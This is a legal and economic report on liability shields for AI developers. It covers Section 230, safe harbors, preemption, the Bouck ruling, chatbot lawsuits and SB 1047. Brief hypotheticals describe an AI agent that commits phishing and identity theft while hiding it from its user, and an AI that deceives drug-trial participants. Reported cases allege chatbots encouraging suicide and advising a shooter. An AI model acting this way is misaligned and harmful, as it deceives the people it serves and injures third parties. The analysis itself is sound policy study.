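# Liability shields for AI developers: Section 230, safe harbors and federal preemption

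## How liability affects a developer's precautions, and what a shield changes

A liability shield is any legal rule that stops or limits claims against a company for harm its product causes. Lawmakers, companies and legal scholars in the United States have argued since 2024 over whether AI developers should have one. An early dispute was over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Some members of Congress now want federal law to override the laws states have passed.

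In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide (Reti and Weil, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, 2026). But much of the argument about shields concerns harm that hasn't happened yet, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to build. It centers on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and expensive models. Supporters of a shield fear that lawsuits will slow a useful technology. Critics reply that a company that doesn't pay for harm will spend less on preventing it.

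### How a company comes to pay, and how it can avoid paying

Injury claims mostly fall under tort law, which state judges have built up case by case. The most general claim is negligence. A company has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others, called a duty of care, and an injured person has to prove that the company breached this duty and that the breach caused the injury. Courts judge reasonable care narrowly. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have sufficed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped draft state AI bills, expects judges in AI cases to ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have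 built the system.

Under product liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a unit that left the factory different from its design, even if the maker was careful. The rule is more lenient for faults in the design itself, where most complaints about an AI model would fall. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 guide for judges moved design cases to a "risk-utility" test that works more like negligence. Full strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careless, applies to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A state's attorney general can also sue for civil penalties, which a 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act set at up to $10 million for a first violation, according to AI Frontiers' *We're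 Not Ready for AI Liability*.

A developer might escape these claims in three ways. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that others provide, and a developer could argue that it covers a chatbot's output. A safe harbor removes or limits liability for companies that meet stated conditions. Under an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026, the main condition was a published safety plan (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Because tort law is mostly state law, Congress could use preemption to eliminate a large class of claims without replacing them, unless it adds a savings clause listing the state laws or claims that survive.

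### A model of the developer's choice

The standard economic account treats care as something a firm buys. Let x be its spending on precautions, p(x) the probability of harm, which falls as x rises, and H the size of the harm. The best spending for society as a whole is the x that minimizes

x + p(x)H.

A firm under strict liability looks only at the part of the harm it will have to pay for. Let A be the most it can pay, and s the share of claims that the law lets through. The firm minimizes

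x + s · p(x) · min(H, A).

When s is 1 and A is above H, the two expressions are the same and the firm's interest matches society's. A shield lowers s, which creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. This is the critics' central objection to shields. A low A has much the same effect even without a shield. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it can cause.

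In an invented example, a system could do $10 billion of harm, and a $15 million precaution would cut the probability of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth taking for society because it reduces expected harm by $50 million. The table gives each firm's expected cost.

| Firm and legal rule | With the precaution | Without it | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, no shield | $65 million | $100 million | Yes |
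| Can pay $2 billion, no shield | $25 million | $20 million | No |
| Immune from all claims | $15 million | $0 | No |
| Can pay $2 billion, safe harbor for taking the precaution | $15 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Either firm, safe harbor for $1 million of paperwork | $16 million | $1 million | No |

In this example, a safe harbor's effect on precautions depends almost entirely on what a firm must do to qualify. A harbor that requires the precaution itself makes the $2 billion firm safer than full liability does. A harbor that requires only paperwork leaves that firm as careless as before and leads the larger, solvent firm to drop a precaution it would otherwise have bought. Victims collect nothing under either harbor, whereas without one they could have collected $2 billion from the smaller firm and the full $10 billion from the larger.

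In this example, the precaution pays for itself only when s times min(H, A) exceeds $3 billion, so under a partial shield the solvent firm keeps buying it until the shield has removed 70% of claims, and then stops. Real precautions come in many sizes, so care would probably fall more gradually.

The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care owes nothing, as under the well-designed safe harbor. If courts counted the $15 million precaution as due care, the $2 billion firm would buy it to avoid $20 million in expected liability. The economist Steven Shavell proved the general result in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): firms with too few assets to cover the harm can still take efficient care under negligence when they would take less under strict liability. But if their assets are low enough (below $1.5 billion in the example), negligence also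 fails to make the precaution worth its cost to them. Negligence also depends on the court knowing what due care is and the victim being able to prove that the firm didn't take it.

### The critics' case

Shavell argues that a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage treats that damage as if it were $30,000. People and firms in this position therefore take too little care, and they also enter dangerous businesses that they ought to stay out of. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

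People and firms with few assets are also reluctant to buy liability insurance. For a person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that person would never have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory, and if insurers can observe a firm's care and set its premium accordingly, the firm takes the right amount of care. If insurers cannot observe care, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes none, because taking care would not change what it pays. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep out firms with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

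How far this applies to frontier developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would keep funding them after such a loss. Those answers rest on mid-2025 finances, which are already old for this industry, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. No firm could cover a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion by an estimate cited in Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Trout also reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that firms take less care when they cannot pay.

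A liability shield reduces the incentive to take precautions most for firms that could have paid damages. A judgment-proof firm, which lacks the assets to pay a large judgment in full, already had much less incentive to prevent a very large harm.

Weil's case is about risk to people who aren't the developer's customers. When a chatbot harms its users, they can switch to a competitor, and the developer loses business. But a weapon that a model helped design can kill people who were never customers. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the textbook answer is to make whoever causes it pay. According to Weil's summary of his law review article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current law falls short because victims must prove negligence and the worst harms are too large for anyone to pay for.

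To illustrate the problem of proof, he imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it hides this from the user. The user wasn't careless, so a negligence claim against the user would fail. The victims may also be unable to name a particular step that would have stopped the agent. In that case a negligence claim against the developer would fail too, and nobody would compensate them. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if the victims couldn't identify such a step.

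*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, to address harms too large for a developer to pay for. If an AI system running a drug trial deceived 100 people into taking part, and each suffered $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If a jury also found that deploying so deceptive a system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, and each plaintiff would collect a further $20 million. The developer would therefore pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money.

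Weil acknowledges serious obstacles. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm, and someone has to produce the 0.2% estimate. He would also require insurance that scales with a system's dangerous capabilities. The scheme also depends on near misses. The deterrent weakens if developers expect few of them, or learn to prevent small failures without reducing the large risk.

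These arguments lead critics to distrust safe harbors in particular. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which it calls a cruder proxy for liability insurance. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to letting developers choose their own safety auditors and argues that an insurer at least has its own capital at stake. Insurance cannot replace liability, however, because a company that faces no liability has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that insurance probably will not work alone.

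### What the other side says

A developer often captures only a small part of the benefit its product creates. Suppose the product in the invented example is worth $500 million to the public, of which the developer can collect $60 million. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay in full faces $65 million in costs and keeps the product off the market, so society loses a net gain of $435 million. Under negligence, the firm spends $15 million on the precaution and releases the product. This is a large part of why the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence for AI, since it is more sensitive to benefits that go to others. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize developers for the benefits they cannot collect. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $5 million would be enough. But a legislature would have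 to know which products deserve the money, and Weil accepts that people can reasonably dispute how well existing subsidies are targeted.

Liability also depends on tracing a harm to its cause. Weil thinks many AI harms will be traceable to a particular system, unlike the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, but he concedes that there are exceptions. For example, one American company releases a model openly, foreign rivals learn from it, their progress pushes a second American company to hurry, and the second company's system hurts someone. No court would make the first company pay, so s is below 1 even without a shield. This is a good reason to doubt that liability alone is enough, but a weaker reason for a shield, which would also remove claims for harms that can be traced.

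If a criminal misuses a general-purpose model to do damage, the criminal is to blame, and a developer held liable for every user's actions may cut off many honest users. But criminals usually don't have the money to pay damages. Shavell's discussion of remedies offers a sensible test: extending liability to another party reduces risk to the degree that this party has assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. One that has published the model for anyone to download has far less control afterwards, although it chose to publish.

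Without liability, reputation and regulation might still lead developers to take precautions. In the economic literature that Trout reviews, reputation is a substantial incentive when the victims are customers, but a much weaker one when they are bystanders. A shield against ordinary complaints by paying users would therefore reduce safety less than a shield against liability for catastrophes. The Illinois bill offered something closer to the second. Regulation can force a firm to take a precaution even if the firm has few assets, but Shavell identifies two weaknesses. The regulator must know what to require, and a firm that complies still pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may do too much of a risky activity. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability consistently. Weil responds that a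 regulator needs agreement about the risks beforehand, whereas a court can wait for an actual injury.

Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that investigates its model's dangers and records them creates evidence that can be used against it in a lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. Because society relies heavily on AI developers to find these risks, liability alone could make things worse. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. Complete immunity would remove the reason to hide bad findings, but also one of the reasons to fix the problems they reveal.

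### Evidence from small aircraft

The closest thing to an experiment on liability shields comes from small private planes, known as general aviation. Manufacturers could be sued over any plane they had ever built, some from the 1930s. By the early 1990s, Cessna and Beech had stopped production and Piper had gone bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' product liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were more than 18 years old.

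The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used that cutoff in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) and found that planes became less likely to crash when their makers could no longer be sued. Tabarrok put the fall in the probability of an accident at about 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). An earlier version of the paper (2008) compared older and younger planes before and after the law, from 1982 to 2003, and found a fall of about 11% after allowing for age, model and year of manufacture. The fall was nearly 12% when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law was in force. The effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes also showed a fall, but it was not statistically significant.

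The explanation is moral hazard among pilots and owners, who took more care once they or their families could no longer sue the manufacturer. They retired old planes sooner, flew less at night, and wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

This result is hard to apply to AI. The manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could hardly make them safer or less safe, so the researchers could isolate the change in users' care. With AI, the question is how a shield would change the developers' own care. In Helland and Tabarrok's theory, reducing manufacturers' liability normally makes them less careful and users more careful, with an uncertain overall effect. Pilots also have a great deal of control over whether they crash, while victims of a cyberattack have almost no control over the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules,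 argues persuasively in a model bill on product liability that the developer controls the design, the training data and the test results. The 1994 law also left manufacturers fully liable for every recent plane.

Evidence from the same industry better supports the worry about over-deterrence. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Much else about flying changed in those decades, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would apply to AI wherever lawsuits kept people using an older, less safe system.

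### The nuclear bargain

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shields nuclear reactor operators by limiting what they can owe the public after an accident, but it requires them to carry insurance up to that limit so that there is money for victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. Each plant site must have $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. Congress decides whether to pay for damage beyond that. After a severe release of radiation, operators must waive most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

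In the invented example, this pool would cover the whole $10 billion, whereas both safe harbors left victims with nothing. It is less clear whether the pool makes operators more careful. A careless operator pays the same share of the second layer as a careful one, and the average premium for the first layer was only about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Much of the pressure to run reactors safely has to come from the commission's licensing and safety rules.

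No American nuclear accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island, the worst, cost the insurers about $71 million. Opponents call the cap on liability a subsidy and point to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Weil rejects the arrangement for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe, so developers should carry the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers. The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs borrows the shared pool but not the cap. Frontier developers would be jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay, which would give each a reason to monitor the others.

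## Whether Section 230 covers what an AI system generates

Congress wrote Section 230 for websites and internet providers, and it didn't require them to buy insurance in return for their liability shield, as nuclear operators had to. If the statute also covers what an AI system writes, developers already have a broad shield and need no new law. The few rulings so far suggest that it usually doesn't, but trial judges issued them early in each case.

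### What the statute protects

The main sentence of Section 230 protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". Cope (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that this includes Facebook, a community message board and even a person who forwards someone else's email. A company that runs a chatbot would probably qualify too.

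Section 230 protects a service only from claims that treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, describes how judges apply this condition. They take each claim separately and ask what duty the service allegedly broke. If that duty would require the service to monitor what other people post, Section 230 bars the claim.

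Congress was reacting to court decisions under which a service that removed some offensive posts became liable for the ones it missed, so removing nothing was legally safer. To fix this, Congress also made Section 230 preempt any state law that conflicts with it. The statute does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or some sex-trafficking cases.

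The condition that matters most for AI is that the information must come from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A piece of text can therefore have more than one provider, and a developer that is one of them cannot use Section 230 to escape claims over that text.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

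Read literally, the words "in part" would remove most of the protection, because a website that fixes a typo has arguably helped to develop a post. The Ninth Circuit read them more narrowly in 2008 in a case against Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had a room with people who wanted one. Users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site filtered listings by the answers. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly illegal content, because it required those answers and sorted people by them. But the site kept its protection for what users chose to write in a blank box, even if some of it was discriminatory.

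Under the material contribution test, a service loses Section 230 protection if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Helping people communicate isn't enough. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gives two examples in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a mother sued the operator of an anonymous discussion site over features that she argued had facilitated the drug sale that led to her son's death. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), men sexually assaulted an underage boy who had met them on a dating app. Both plaintiffs blamed the features that connected people, and both largely lost because those features worked the same way for lawful and unlawful users. Lawyers call such features neutral tools.

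### Four kinds of output

Suppose a web page falsely states that a dentist has a conviction for fraud, and a user asks a chatbot about her.

If the chatbot quotes the page word for word, Section 230 probably protects the developer, because someone else wrote the falsehood and the chatbot passed it on, as a search engine does when it shows a snippet. An Illinois judge ruled for Google on this ground in October 2025 over articles that appeared in its search results, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* by the law professor Eric Goldman. Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham, says the immunity often survives when an AI system pulls out quotations or snippets (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*).

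The question is harder when the chatbot summarizes the page, reporting the conviction in its own words. Under the material contribution test, the developer can reasonably argue that the page supplied everything defamatory and the model changed only the phrasing. But the developer's system wrote the sentences, and courts may give that more weight. In a 2025 case that Goldman also covers, a federal judge treated the data broker LiveRamp as the provider of the profiles it had compiled about people. A Munich court took a similar view of the summaries Google puts above its search results, and issued a temporary injunction because they had tied two publishers to scams, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). The ruling is weak evidence of how Section 230 applies to an accurate summary of a false page, because German law is different and Google's summaries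 made connections that none of the linked pages contained.

Now suppose the page says only that the dentist testified at somebody else's fraud trial, but the chatbot says she was the one convicted. Section 230's protection is weakest here because nobody else provided that accusation. The training data may contain her name and many reports of fraud, but not the claim that injured her.

The user and the model both contribute to advertising copy. If a dentist types a false claim about her treatments and the software only tidies the grammar, the false claim comes from her. But if she asks for a persuasive advertisement and the software adds a made-up cure rate, the unlawful part comes from the model. A court would need to see the prompt and the output to tell these cases apart, and it usually won't have them when the developer first asks for dismissal.

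### Arguments for and against coverage

Supporters of coverage point out that other people supply the material a model uses. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that ChatGPT resembles a search engine or autocomplete, because it draws on public information and responds to what users type. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who advise companies at the law firm Katten, apply the neutral tools cases. They reason that a generative tool depends on the user's input and works the same way whether or not the user is honest, so it deserves the same protection as a tool that suggests keywords.

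The training data argument is weak because it would also imply that a journalist's sentences, which draw on things other people wrote, are not the journalist's own. The neutral tools argument is better, but it works best where the user asks for the unlawful statement outright. The features in *Dyroff* and *Grindr* carried messages that users had composed, whereas a generative model may produce words its user never thought of.

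Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not protect what generative AI tools produce. Sharma thinks a chatbot's personalized answers look more like authored speech than neutral hosting. Collin Walke, an Oklahoma lawyer whom Nolan also interviewed, reads the statute the same way because the platform's own code generates the content. But he notes that courts have tended to extend the protection as far as they can, and that a judge could treat a model as neutral software that merely processes the user's input.

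Supporters also argue that a large developer can afford years of litigation over a few bad outputs, while a startup that builds a product on someone else's model may not survive one lawsuit. This concern is real, but it supports changing the law more than it supports their reading of "another information content provider".

### Bouck and Suddeth

In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco decided two cases about fraudulent ads on the same day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his decision in one of them, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. The plaintiffs had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads that led to WhatsApp groups, where scammers talked them into buying a Chinese penny stock that became nearly worthless. At least 86 versions of the ads featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst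 at Bank of America.

The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, a tool that adds AI-generated text and images to an advertisement. Judge Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool repeated his phrase and added new copy, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without a scammer's prompt, but he still considered the language Meta's creation. He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

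At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Seeborg found only that Meta might have written some of the fraudulent text. Baran and her coauthors still think the decision went further than it had to. Seeborg could have held that Meta materially contributed to the advertisements without calling it their creator. The label matters because a company that assists a fraud is normally liable only if it knew about the fraud, whereas the creator of a false advertisement can be liable without intent to deceive.

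Seeborg also thought a jury could infer that Meta knew, because the advertisements were so implausible that anyone who glanced at them would have been suspicious. Meta argued that software does much of the reviewing, but Seeborg said that choosing to use software was no excuse. Goldman complains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge gave little thought to when a machine can be said to know something. This part of the decision could matter a great deal to AI developers, because no employee reads most of what a chatbot writes.

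In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in similar advertisements. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that Meta had helped to write them. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of their claims and dismissed the complaint, but allowed them to amend it. Both cases involved the same company, judge and type of scam, but they differed in what the plaintiffs alleged about who wrote the advertisements. Goldman suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 covers a model's output only when the model repeats existing material verbatim.

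Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* case in June 2026, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks many class actions that use state law to complain of false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 on the theory that Meta helped write the scammers' lies. Meta argued that this theory made the case about false statements that led people to buy stock, and Seeborg agreed. In July another judge in the same court followed him in two related cases, and nobody ever had to prove what Meta's tool wrote for the scammers.

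### A defense to liability, not an immunity from suit

Section 230 is valuable to companies in large part because it can end a lawsuit early. Until August 2026, companies in the Ninth Circuit could hope to appeal immediately if a trial judge rejected a Section 230 defense. Meta tried this in a group of cases in which plaintiffs claim that social media companies designed their products to addict young people. More than 3,000 such lawsuits are in the federal courts, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

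The Ninth Circuit refused to hear the appeal because it read Section 230 as a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. An immunity from suit protects a company from having to go through a trial, so the company loses that protection for good if it can't appeal until the case ends. An appeals court can still enforce a defense to liability at that point. To treat Section 230 as an immunity from suit, the judges wanted explicit language ruling out a trial, like that in a federal public health statute that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighboring states, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

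Where a state law conflicts with Section 230, the statute forbids anyone to bring a "cause of action" (a legal claim) under that law, and it separately rules out liability. Meta argued that the ban on bringing claims should mean something more, since the other ban already covers liability. The judges replied that the ban on claims might refer to requests for court orders rather than damages, or that Congress might have repeated itself.

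A company that loses its first motion may therefore have to pay for discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony, and possibly for a trial before any appeals court looks at the defense. Cope argues that the expense will fall hardest on small services and will push them to delete lawful posts at the first legal threat. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) recalls the warning in the Roommates.com decision about websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites", and reports that Cox has endorsed that reading of his statute. On the other side, EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, points out that repeated appeals in the middle of a case make it longer and more expensive.

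The ruling doesn't stop judges from dismissing weak cases at the outset, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. A trial judge can also permit an early appeal, although the judge in the social media cases had refused Meta's request for one. The ruling most hurts companies whose defense depends on disputed facts. That would include many AI developers, since the dispute will often be about how much of the text came from the model. Such a developer might never owe damages and still spend heavily on lawyers, so it has some reason to avoid being sued even under a shield.

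### What chatbot developers argue instead

When Section 230 does not apply, a plaintiff still has to prove a case. Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that housing discrimination laws do not cover a person's choice of roommate. Developers have mostly fought the chatbot cases by contesting the underlying claims.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. According to Akin's *Open AI Moves to Dismiss Defamation Claim in Georgia Federal Court* (2023), OpenAI argued that it had warned users not to treat output as verified fact, that nobody had published the statement, and that it was not at fault. The case later returned to a Georgia state court, where a judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that the journalist had not believed the accusation, and that Walters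 had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor damage to himself. OpenAI won without relying on Section 230, which is least likely to cover invented accusations like this one.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on her case, told Nolan that the company never pleaded Section 230, and he took this as a sign that it doubted the defense. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The free speech group FIRE backed an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Character.AI and its co-defendant Google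 agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had ruled on the First Amendment question.

A successful First Amendment defense would be worth more to developers than Section 230, because Congress could not repeal it. It would also apply to text that the developer's own system composed, where Section 230 is weakest.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company in a California state court that August. OpenAI responded in a November court filing that ChatGPT had not caused his death, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. News reports at the time said that OpenAI's filing also raised Section 230, so developers have not entirely given up on the statute.

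*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, is more about OpenAI's legal duty. The gunman killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on timing, location and weapons, and the widow of one victim sued in May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor filed another suit in August.

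The duty argument is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs, because courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime. The argument would be weaker if the conversations gave clear signs of what the gunman intended. Section 230 might have kept a court from examining those conversations.

### The bill to exclude generative AI

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, tried to settle the matter in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have added an exception for generative AI to Section 230, so that developers could not use the law against civil claims or criminal charges over what their systems produce. Walke explains the bill as a precaution by Hawley, who expected courts to keep expanding the protection. *Bouck* suggests that the danger was smaller than he feared, but it is one trial judge's decision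 and does not bind other courts as a statute would have.

Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023. A single senator can block that procedure, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Hawley has continued to call for repealing all of Section 230.

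## Duties, penalties and safe harbors in bills on advanced AI

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to take a defense away from developers without creating a new duty. California legislators went further in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have written a duty of care for the largest AI models into state law. The bill passed both houses in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

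### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The developer's duties under the bill concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

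Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, it had to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. That ban went beyond ordinary negligence law, under which courts seldom question the decision to offer a product at all.

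To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would look at the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, and how thoroughly it had investigated the risks. These factors were relevant but not conclusive, so a developer with an excellent written protocol could still lose the case.

### Who could sue, and for how much

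Only the state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety duties. Victims kept whatever claims they already had under tort law.

If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, it could reach 30%. For a model trained on $500 million of computing power, the limits would be $50 million and $150 million. Because the limits depended on the cost of computing power, a disaster carried the same maximum penalty as a single injury. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill didn't cap these damages or specify whose losses they would cover.

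Two other provisions limited the ways a developer could avoid paying. The first barred contracts that shifted a developer's liability to customers in exchange for access to the model. The second let a court make all of a group of affiliated companies pay if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit liability, and this would keep the state from collecting. The second provision would have helped the state collect from a rich company that put its AI work in a poor subsidiary, but not from a startup that didn't have the money.

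### The August amendments and the veto

An earlier version let the attorney general seek penalties for careless safety practices before any harm occurred. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed this power in August 2024. Under the final version, the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation, but could seek penalties before any harm only if the threat was imminent. Wiener also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division in the state government, removed the threat of perjury charges over developers' safety certifications, and replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" with one of reasonable care.

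Anthropic had pushed for the change in enforcement. It argued in a July letter that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should hold companies responsible for outcomes and not police their methods in advance. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for harms a company can pay for, but weaker for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because the damages could exceed what a developer is able to pay.

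OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta, which published its Llama models for anyone to download, objected to being held responsible for what other people did with them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

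Newsom's veto message had little to do with liability. In the part that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) quotes, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the system's actual risks. He argued that small, specialized models could be just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He was right that cost is a crude measure of danger, but that is mostly a reason to cover more models, and the bill he vetoed would at least have covered the largest ones.

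### Would developers have been liable for any misuse?

The final text of SB 1047 would not have made developers liable for everything a user did, although opponents often said it would. A fraud or a single murder planned with a chatbot was not a critical harm, nor was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. Even after a mass-casualty attack, the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer had broken one of its duties, most of which required only reasonable care.

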